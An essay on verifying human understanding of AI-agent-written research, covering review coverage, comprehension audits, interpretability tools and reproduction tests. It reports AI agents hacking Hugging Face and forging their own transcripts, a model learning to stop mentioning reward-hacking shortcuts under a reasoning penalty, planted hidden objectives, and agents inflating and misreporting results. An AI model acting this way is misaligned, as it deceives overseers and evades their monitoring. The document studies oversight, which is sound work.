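Participants' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86 percent. The groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the higher scores may just reflect more curious people. But all six handed in AI-written code, and a reviewer could not have told from the finished programs who understood them.

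Other experiments fit this pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In a separate set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

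None of these participants were frontier researchers supervising agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than their assistant did, because people using agents don't have to think through each question. Still, the results suggest that people can rely heavily on automation and understand the work if they keep asking why, which is roughly what Laboratory A's staff would have to do.

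The pilot studies are also relevant to anyone who plans to test understanding. In the first, 35 percent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent still did, despite a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising automation in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate what they can and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely run the process lose the skill to run it and know less about its current state when the alarm sounds. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for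 more than about half an hour if very little happened.

Suppose one in 200 AI-written code changes contains a serious flaw and a reviewer reads ten changes a day. The reviewer will come across a flaw about once a month. If the agents improve until only one change in 2,000 is flawed, that will happen about once every ten months, and the reviewer will have approved nearly 2,000 sound changes in between. Fewer flaws are good, but the reviewer becomes less likely to notice the next one.

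*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* brings together research on how this happens. People who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely. People who see a machine's answer before forming their own opinion tend to agree with it. Even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. This assumption is especially risky in automated AI research, where agents may also have written the tests.

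Much of that evidence comes from outside AI research, but code review shows signs of the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. This is compatible with their own finding that fewer agent-written changes go without any review, because more changes may be getting a reviewer while each reviewer pays less attention.

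Some laboratory employees say they now read little of the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement this year that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work. Anthropic quoted an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher "roon", mentioned earlier, has described the same change.

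Three people are too small a sample to generalize from, and employees who feel they have lost track may be more likely to say so publicly than those who don't. Their colleagues may be reading code carefully or keeping up in other ways. But Selsam and the Anthropic employee admitted something unflattering about their own work, which makes their accounts more credible. Anyone drafting a red line that depends on researchers reading code should allow for the possibility that many of them already don't.

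### What a coverage figure can prove

Low review coverage is fairly strong evidence of a problem when agents write the code. A human author knows what they wrote even if they skip review, but an agent's unreviewed change may be one that nobody has read. There may still be an innocent explanation, since the researcher may have specified the change in detail, read it without recording a review, or relied on a formal proof that the new code does the same as the old. An inspector who saw 20 percent coverage would therefore have good reason to question the staff, but not enough evidence to conclude that they had crossed a comprehension line.

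High coverage proves only that somebody recorded an approval, and a laboratory under pressure could easily raise the figure. Suppose people have reviewed 40 of 100 changes. If the laboratory combines the other 60 into one pull request and an engineer approves it, coverage rises from 40 percent to 100 percent (41 of 41). Measuring coverage by lines of code would prevent this, but it would not stop two engineers from simply agreeing to approve whatever each other's agents produce.

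Inspectors could catch some of this by checking whether the claimed reviews were physically possible. If 100 people claim to have reviewed 2 million lines in one day, spending two hours each, then each must have read 10,000 lines an hour, at least 20 times faster than careful reviewers manage. A 600-line change approved two minutes after it was opened would raise the same doubt. A laboratory could respond by leaving each change open on a screen for longer, so plausible timings would not prove that anyone had read the code.

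A better check would be to adapt the sabotage test that Chan and his co-authors propose, and plant flaws in some of the changes that go to human reviewers. If flaws are spread evenly across all changes, the share that people catch is

*coverage × share of flaws that reviewers notice*

A laboratory with 95 percent review coverage, whose reviewers notice one in five of the flaws in the work they review, would catch 19 percent of all flaws. A laboratory with 40 percent coverage, whose reviewers notice three in five, would catch 24 percent. A red line at 50 percent coverage would penalise the second laboratory even though it catches more flaws. Testing reviewers with planted flaws would reveal this difference, but a reviewer can spot an error in code without being able to explain why the team wanted the change or what its experiments showed.

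## Can researchers be examined on what they approved?

A more direct way to find out whether people understand a change is to have them explain it. Asking them whether they understand is easier but much less useful, because a researcher who has lost track of an agent's work may not realise it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

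The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 test this understanding directly, in an oral examination.

### How an audit works

The auditors need an expert's technical skill and about two weeks to learn how the particular laboratory works. They can see its code, experiments and release plans, and how it divides its computing power. They use this access to find contributions to examine, such as a new training recipe or dataset. They choose some because the work is important or new, some because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers comment less, and some at random, to follow trends across the whole laboratory.

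The auditors then read the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the team. If they find that people were closely involved, or that little could go wrong, they can drop the audit and write a short report explaining why. They can't drop an audit that they picked at random.

The team hears about the audit only after this preparation. The meeting has to follow soon enough that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch. Postponing it doesn't help, because a contribution that misses the deadline goes on hold until the meeting takes place. The laboratory decides who attends, but the auditors check the names against the project's history and can call in others.

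The meeting is similar to a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed during development. They can use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They also have to say when an answer relies on something they learned after they finished the work.

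How much they need to know depends on the topic:

| Required understanding | What it covers | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | What happens to a run that crashes halfway? |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | How did you calculate this score, and did you see any anomalies? |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | What does the field as a whole know about this? |

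The auditors judge the team together, so a team of five could pass on the knowledge of a single member.

### Grades, and two invented cases

A team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. A team with gaps only in less critical areas passes conditionally and gets a deadline for closing them. A team with even one critical gap fails. The laboratory must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team has caught up. The internal pause is important for successor systems because a laboratory's agents may otherwise use an unreleased model to build the next one.

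If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. It can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the original meeting, because a second one would give the team more time to study.

Bodkin and his co-authors illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In the first, a team of five has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. When asked what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software excludes it. A colleague checks the code and finds that it gives such runs the median score of the completed ones, so a crashed run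 could beat a finished one. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails.

Review coverage in this case was 100 percent, and only a follow-up question revealed the gap. The case is invented, so it isn't evidence that audits work, but it's a plausible example of what reviewers might miss.

In the second case, an engineer ran a set of tests twice because one score had swung by six points. She can list three possible causes but doesn't know which one was responsible, and she admits she can't justify discarding the first run. She passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because she understands what she did and what she doesn't know.

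The rule behind this second grade encourages honesty, because people have less reason to hide a mistake if they can admit it without failing. But a rival state might be alarmed to learn that a laboratory had dropped an inconvenient test result. A red line based on comprehension would not catch careless science by people who understand what they are doing.

### No trial so far

No frontier laboratory had tried a comprehension audit when the proposal appeared, and there was no public sign of one by early December. But outside evaluators have gained much better access to the two leading companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

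One of the four, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo does not plan to examine OpenAI's staff, but evaluators who already work inside a company would need relatively little extra access to do so.

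Bodkin and colleagues propose a small trial in which two auditors would carry out 22 audits in about three months. This would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the time to set up their access. The auditors would grade separately before comparing notes, and should agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings.

If the auditors found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood everything or the examination was too easy. One way to find out would be to include a few people who don't know the work, such as engineers from another department, without telling the auditors, and see whether they fail them.

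### How many audits are enough?

Suppose that a share *f* of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability *D* of finding at least one failure is therefore

*D = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Solving for the number of audits gives

*n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)*

If 25 percent of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, the formula gives 16.01, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and his co-authors consider this a modest quarterly budget. For the same chance, auditors need 44 audits if 10 percent of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5 percent would.

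Finding a single failure is useful to a laboratory because it leads to closer scrutiny and a repair. But a trigger for a response between states should rarely be set off by a reasonably careful laboratory. If 5 percent of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 58 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and a state that responded to a single failure would then accuse the laboratory.

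A failure rate of 5 percent might even be good. Teams would surely have failed some such examinations when people wrote all the code, but nobody has measured how often.

### A trigger based on several failures

States could instead require more audits and count the failures. The probability of exactly *k* failures in *n* audits is

*P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × fᵏ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

Suppose the auditors examine 44 contributions and the trigger is six or more failures. On average they would find 2.2 failures at a laboratory with a 5 percent failure rate and 11 at one with a 25 percent rate, so six separates the two fairly well:

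| True failure rate | At least 1 failure in 17 audits | At least 6 failures in 44 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 2% |
| 10% | 83% | 27% |
| 15% | 94% | 66% |
| 25% | 99% | 98% |

The 5 percent laboratory sets off the second trigger by mistake about 2 percent of the time, and the 25 percent laboratory escapes it about 2 percent of the time. For laboratories in between, the outcome depends a good deal on luck. States would have to agree in advance which failure rates they could tolerate, then choose the trigger to match.

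A 2 percent error rate also accumulates over repeated audits. If auditors repeated the exercise every quarter for five years, a laboratory that stayed at 5 percent throughout would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring a second sample of 44 to confirm the first would cut this to about 1 percent, but a 25 percent laboratory would then escape detection about 4 percent of the time in each round, instead of 2, and the result would take longer. At the pace planned for the trial, two auditors would need 22 weeks for each sample, so a state that wanted faster results would want several pairs working in parallel.

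All of these figures rely on three assumptions, and real audits might break any of them.

Bodkin and his co-authors would report results for randomly chosen contributions separately from results for those that auditors pick because of warning signs. The latter will probably fail more often than average, so combining the two would make the laboratory look worse than it is. A laboratory could also make itself look better by registering hundreds of trivial contributions that anybody could explain.

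The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but one team's bad habits are likely to affect everything it does. As an extreme example, suppose the 44 audits cover four contributions from each of 11 teams, and each team passes or fails all four. It then takes at least two bad teams to produce six failures. If 5 percent of teams are bad, the chance of a false alarm rises from 2 to 10 percent. If 25 percent are bad, the chance of missing the problem rises from 2 to 20 percent. Auditors could reduce this effect by spreading their sample over more teams.

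Finally, auditors have to grade consistently. If they wrongly fail one sound contribution in 20, a laboratory with a true failure rate of 5 percent appears to have a rate of nearly 10 percent, and its chance of a false alarm rises to about 26 percent. If they miss half the real failures, a laboratory with a true failure rate of 25 percent escapes detection about half the time. Agreement on 90 percent of ratings may be good enough for a trial but would be a weak basis for sanctions.

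So the case for acting on the count alone is fairly weak. After six failures, it would make more sense to take a larger sample and demand an explanation before acting.

### How other fields examine people

Some dangerous industries already require people to pass an examination before they can work. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator after a written examination and an operating test. A would-be pilot has to answer an examiner's questions on the ground and then fly the aircraft. These examinations test a person's general competence, whereas a comprehension audit concerns one piece of work. In that respect it is closer to the European rules on medicines, which require a "Qualified Person" to certify each batch before the company can sell it.

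Examiners in these fields have a big advantage. Because the physics of a reactor is well understood, they can write questions with known answers and use a simulator to see what an operator would do in an emergency. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that existing licences cover systems built on established theory, whereas AI systems are less well understood.

AI research also changes too fast for a fixed syllabus. Auditors have to prepare a new examination for every contribution, often about a method that is only weeks old and that the researchers being examined know better than anyone else. Auditors can check an answer about crashed runs against the code, but not an answer about whether a new way of rewarding the model will make it less honest. They would also learn little from a general licence, because a researcher who qualified in January may be directing agents on something different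 by June.

The EU's AI Act takes a looser approach. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where AI looks for bleeding in brain scans and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The radiologist needs to know when the tool is likely to be wrong, but doesn't have to explain how its makers trained it. The Act doesn't specify very well how much overseers have to understand, and Article 14 doesn't require an examination. It is a precedent for the principle that oversight requires understanding, but not for testing the researchers who build a system.

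Scientists face a similar expectation, but no formal test. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that scientists who use such agents must answer questions from colleagues and the public about the research. A comprehension audit would make this duty a condition for continuing the work.

### Cramming for the examination

A team that has approved something it doesn't understand might study it just before meeting the auditors. Short notice makes this harder, and auditors can depart from their agenda when an answer sounds rehearsed. Missing documentation also counts against the team. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) proposes that scientists keep a short record during AI-assisted work so that others can check which choices the AI shaped. A laboratory could do the same, although an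 AI agent could probably write a convincing record of decisions that no person had thought about.

The ban on AI-generated answers needs supervision too, because many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after being told not to. Auditors can fail a team they suspect of cheating, but watching the team's screens would be safer.

Cramming for an audit has some value, because a team that studies an agent's code out of fear of being audited still comes to understand it, though later than it should. Bodkin and his co-authors expect audits to change behaviour well beyond the contributions that auditors select. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

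### Can the auditors be trusted?

A company's internal auditors may feel pressure to let a release go out on time. External auditors may depend on the company for income, or for access that it can withdraw. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a law requiring external audits, under which the company can't choose its auditor and another body certifies and supervises the auditors.

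Current arrangements fall short of this. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but it still chooses which evaluators get access. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had removed material and whether important findings relied on it, but not to publish the material. Secrecy might be less of an obstacle for comprehension audits, because a grade and a list of topics would reveal little about how a training method works.

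Honest auditors may also struggle to understand what they are examining. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help analyse the evidence. METR was left with doubts about whether those models were truthful.

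In a comprehension audit, examiners could use AI to navigate the code, but they would have to ask the questions and grade the answers from their own understanding. This is more manageable than reading everything, because the team has to explain its work. But it requires auditors who can keep up with frontier researchers in a technical discussion. Few such people are available, and the best often already work for the laboratories.

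### Who takes the blame?

Audits could also punish the wrong people. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A manager might set a pace that leaves an engineer no time to read what they approve, then blame the engineer for failing to answer the auditors' questions.

To prevent this, Bodkin and his co-authors would have the team answer collectively, and only for things it could reasonably be expected to know. Results must not affect anyone's performance review or lead to disciplinary action, and an executive is responsible for fixing a failure. They also want auditors to make allowances for anxiety, disability and language, since the point is to test understanding, not fluency.

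These protections might work within a company, but a red line would strain them. Researchers will find it harder to say "I don't know" if the answer could contribute to sanctions against their country. One compromise would be to keep individual reports inside the laboratory and give other governments only the totals, but those governments would then have to trust whoever did the counting.

### Pressure to weaken the rules

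Companies racing one another have a motive to make the examination easier. Bodkin and colleagues reply that company leaders also have a motive to avoid losing track of their own research, and that published results would make backsliding visible. They see Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit independent evaluators as an encouraging sign that companies can compete on safety too.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed two months later but argues that they don't meet that commitment. Neither company has promised to have its staff's understanding tested. Bodkin and his co-authors accept that the best answer to competitive pressure would be an outside requirement that binds all the competitors. No single government can impose such a requirement on competitors in different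 countries.

### Research that auditors never see

Auditors can sample only the work they know about. If a laboratory registers 180 contributions and hides another 20, auditing all 180 will not reveal what is wrong with the hidden 20. Staff can also use AI on their own machines in ways that are hard to track.

Bodkin and colleagues think large secret projects are unlikely because frontier research needs a great deal of computing power, and laboratories already track what uses it. This argument is reasonable for a full training run but less convincing for the small experiments where new methods often start, since a researcher could run those unnoticed. If such a method later went into a large model, however, the team would have to explain it and where it came from.

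Bodkin and his co-authors do not claim to cover automated research outside the leading companies. Hobbyists already run fully automated research loops on a single chip, with nobody reviewing the intermediate steps. Bodkin and his co-authors consider this a much smaller danger for now, because a consequential loop would also need a frontier model, large datasets and far more chips. A secret government project could have all of these, and its managers would not have to let an auditor in.

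## Can changes be interpreted and results reproduced?

Besides questioning a team to learn what its members know, inspectors could examine the research itself. They could use interpretability tools to see how a change altered the model, or have another team try to reproduce the result. Outsiders can do much of this work, so the inspection depends less on how well researchers perform in an interview.

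These tests can't replace the interview, because an outside specialist might be able to explain a change that the laboratory's own staff can't. But if no specialist can explain it with the best available tools, the staff probably can't either.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

When a model processes text, each of its layers turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, hold the intermediate results of the model's computation. To see what a round of training changed, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same text and compare their activations.

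A single activation rarely represents a single idea, so researchers usually start by converting activations into a form that is easier to interpret. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, which might all be legal language or sarcasm. They then look for features that became more active after the training, and turn those features up or down to test whether they affect the model's behaviour.

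In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to study how training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They found a feature, linked to toxic characters in text, that became more active after such training. Increasing its activity made a normal model misbehave, and reducing it made a misbehaving model behave better. The feature also helped predict which models would misbehave. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to correct a misbehaving model.

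A comprehension line would ideally require this sort of explanation. But Wang and his co-authors already knew that the misbehaviour existed and roughly what had caused it, whereas a laboratory checking an agent's new training method wouldn't know what to look for.

Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 that a comparison can reveal something even without such a clue. They found that narrow training leaves a trace in a model's activations, even when the model reads unrelated text. When they added this trace back while the model was writing, its output resembled the training data. An AI agent given this evidence was much better at identifying the training's purpose than one that could only chat with the model. However, the trace largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. Laboratories often train on broad mixtures, so the method may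 be least effective for the most important changes.

### Turning internal activity into text

A newer tool describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The other, *R*, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the

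*distance between h and R(V(h))*

If a description leaves out something important, *R* can't recreate the activation accurately, so the descriptions should become more informative as training goes on.

This process does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and the two copies could in principle develop a private code. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative in all three Claude models they tested. For example, the descriptions mentioned a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. A rival state might still hesitate to rely on the descriptions, since the system that writes them starts as a copy of the system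 under suspicion.

Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how small changes in a layer's activity affect later activity, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into groups, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

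Both tools give a snapshot of one model. To explain a change, a laboratory would have to take readings from the old and new versions, then show that the change caused the difference between the readings.

### Blind tests with a planted flaw

Researchers can measure how well such tools work by training a model to have a hidden flaw and to deny it when asked. Investigators who don't know what the flaw is then use the tools to look for it, and the researchers who trained the model can check their answer.

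In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teams of investigators could find a model's hidden objective. They had trained the model to seek high ratings from the system that scores answers during training, even by exploiting that system's errors. Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data as well as using interpretability tools, so it is hard to say how much the tools contributed.

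AI investigators did less well at first. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an agent working alone on a model like this found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. Running many investigations in parallel and pooling the findings raised this to 42 percent. More recently, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with their text tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data. This would help an inspector, because a company may be more willing to let someone run a tool on its model than to hand over its training data.

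*AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026) tests investigators on a wider range of flaws. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigating agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other AI models to write varied questions. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw and trained the model to hide it.

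*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that these results may not apply to flaws that arise naturally. A planted flaw usually comes from short, narrow training, the kind that left a readable trace in the experiments by Minder and his co-authors.

Even if the success rates did carry over, a clean result would be only modest reassurance. Suppose that one new model in ten has a serious flaw, and that investigators find 42 percent of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model is flawed is

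*(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 6%*

The investigation has reduced the risk from 10 to 6 percent. At a 75 percent success rate, it would reduce the risk to just under 3 percent.

### How far the tools are from a full explanation

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that it now favours research likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Turning a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

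Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where they can measure progress.

A red line therefore can't require a full explanation of a successor's mechanisms, but it could, for example, require a laboratory to run an agreed set of tools before and after each major change and explain any large difference they reveal. The rule would catch only what the tools can detect, but inspectors could at least check that the laboratory had followed it.

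Investigators also need a model to examine. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the reports on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and finds no mention of interpretability or activations in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. METR couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators relied largely on the agents' transcripts, though the agents had researched how to forge or delete them. METR found that agents had altered about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways, and couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. Requiring laboratories to preserve any model involved in a serious incident would cost little compared with training one.

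### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations, which may make it attractive as an indicator for a red line. But Google published evidence in October 2026 that this indicator can fail without anyone intending it to.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

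Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

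A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would have missed one in nine shortcuts at the start and more than one in three at the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, though someone who counted mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

A red line that rewarded laboratories for clean reasoning transcripts would encourage them to penalize models for mentioning shortcuts in their reasoning, even if the laboratories didn't mean to hide anything. Inspectors couldn't tell from the transcripts alone whether a model had stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped mentioning them. They would need to check how the laboratory had trained the model and confirm that no reward or penalty had depended on the reasoning. The same caution applies to internal monitors, because a model trained to satisfy a monitor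 may learn to evade it.

Written reasoning may become less useful even without such a penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew when it was released because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

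Monitoring the reasoning is still worthwhile. According to Henry, OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it wasn't running at the time. An alarming passage is a good reason to investigate, though the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Three ways to reproduce a result

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a model's score on a reasoning test from 60 to 63. Another team could try to confirm this in several ways:

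- **Rerun it.** The team runs the agent's code on the same data and gets 63.
- **Rebuild it.** The team reads the description of the method, writes its own code and gets about 63.
- **Predict from it.** Before running a new experiment, the team says what will happen if, for example, the model is ten times larger or the training data contains no mathematics.

A successful rerun shows that the number came from the code, and a successful rebuild also shows that the description includes the details that matter. Only prediction comes close to testing understanding, because it requires the team to know something about why the method works. Laboratory B could easily rerun and rebuild its opaque method and still be unable to predict when it would fail.

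### What a rerun can catch

AI-written papers often misreport the work behind them. For *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine frontier agents wrote 15 follow-ups each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Rerunning the code and comparing the output with the paper should catch many of these failures.

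But research can be reproducible and still be poor. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. It had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate funds for chips. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work. The agent did all the engineering and provided a single script that reproduced every result, and the researchers found no sign in either case that it had hidden or misrepresented results. The graders nevertheless gave the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

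The agent's judgement was the problem. In one project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the grader called a "huge leap". A rerun would reproduce the failed attempts but wouldn't show that the conclusion didn't follow from them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since. Pal and Mueller found related weaknesses in a larger sample of 103 papers from an automated system that publishes its code. The lower-scoring papers were more likely to have weak comparisons, too few statistical checks and little testing of how results changed with the conditions. An AI reviewer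 gave the scores, so they are only a rough guide.

Agents can now also rerun code well. In CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, an agent receives the code and data from a published study and must get the program working and answer questions about its results. The best agent initially solved 21 percent of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95 percent after researchers corrected grading errors, and they declared the benchmark solved. States could reasonably demand reruns as a minimum because they take little effort, but nearly any competent laboratory could meet that requirement.

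### Rebuilding a method from its description

OpenAI's PaperBench tests the harder task of rebuilding. Agents must reproduce the main results of 20 AI papers without the original code. Graders use checklists that the papers' authors helped write, with 8,316 items in total. When OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025, the best agent averaged 21 percent. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates reached 41 percent after 48 hours of work. Today's models would surely do much better, but the human score shows that a paper may leave out a good deal of what another team needs.

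Epoch AI's October 2026 test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), was harder still. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they hadn't seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour).

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower and drew partly on existing work. After allowing for the extra time and leaving out score improvements that broke the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not usefully improve performance.

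The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms drew on.

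An agent can report a gain from a method that does nothing by running it several times and reporting only the best score. If chance alone makes the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above average, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 20 about 1.9. If the agent saves the random numbers from its best run, anyone who reruns the code with them will get the same inflated score. An inspector should therefore insist on several runs with fresh random numbers and a log of every run the agent made.

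Owen and Bye also report that agents given more help did not match the original result. Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, and Fable 5 received its full text in a separate experiment. This is a reason not to treat a failed rebuild as proof of wrongdoing, because the description may be incomplete, the team may lack the skill, or the original result may have been partly luck.

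### Predicting what happens when a condition changes

*Would this change your answer?* offers a way to score explanations of a model's behaviour. A predictor has to say how the model will behave when researchers change something about its situation. An explanation is useful if it helps the predictor do better:

*uplift = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it*

States could adapt this to research teams. Inspectors would choose 20 variations on an experiment, each with two plausible outcomes, and the team would write down its predictions without AI help before anyone ran the variations. If the team got 16 right, guessing would be an unlikely explanation, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 16 right only 0.6 percent of the time.

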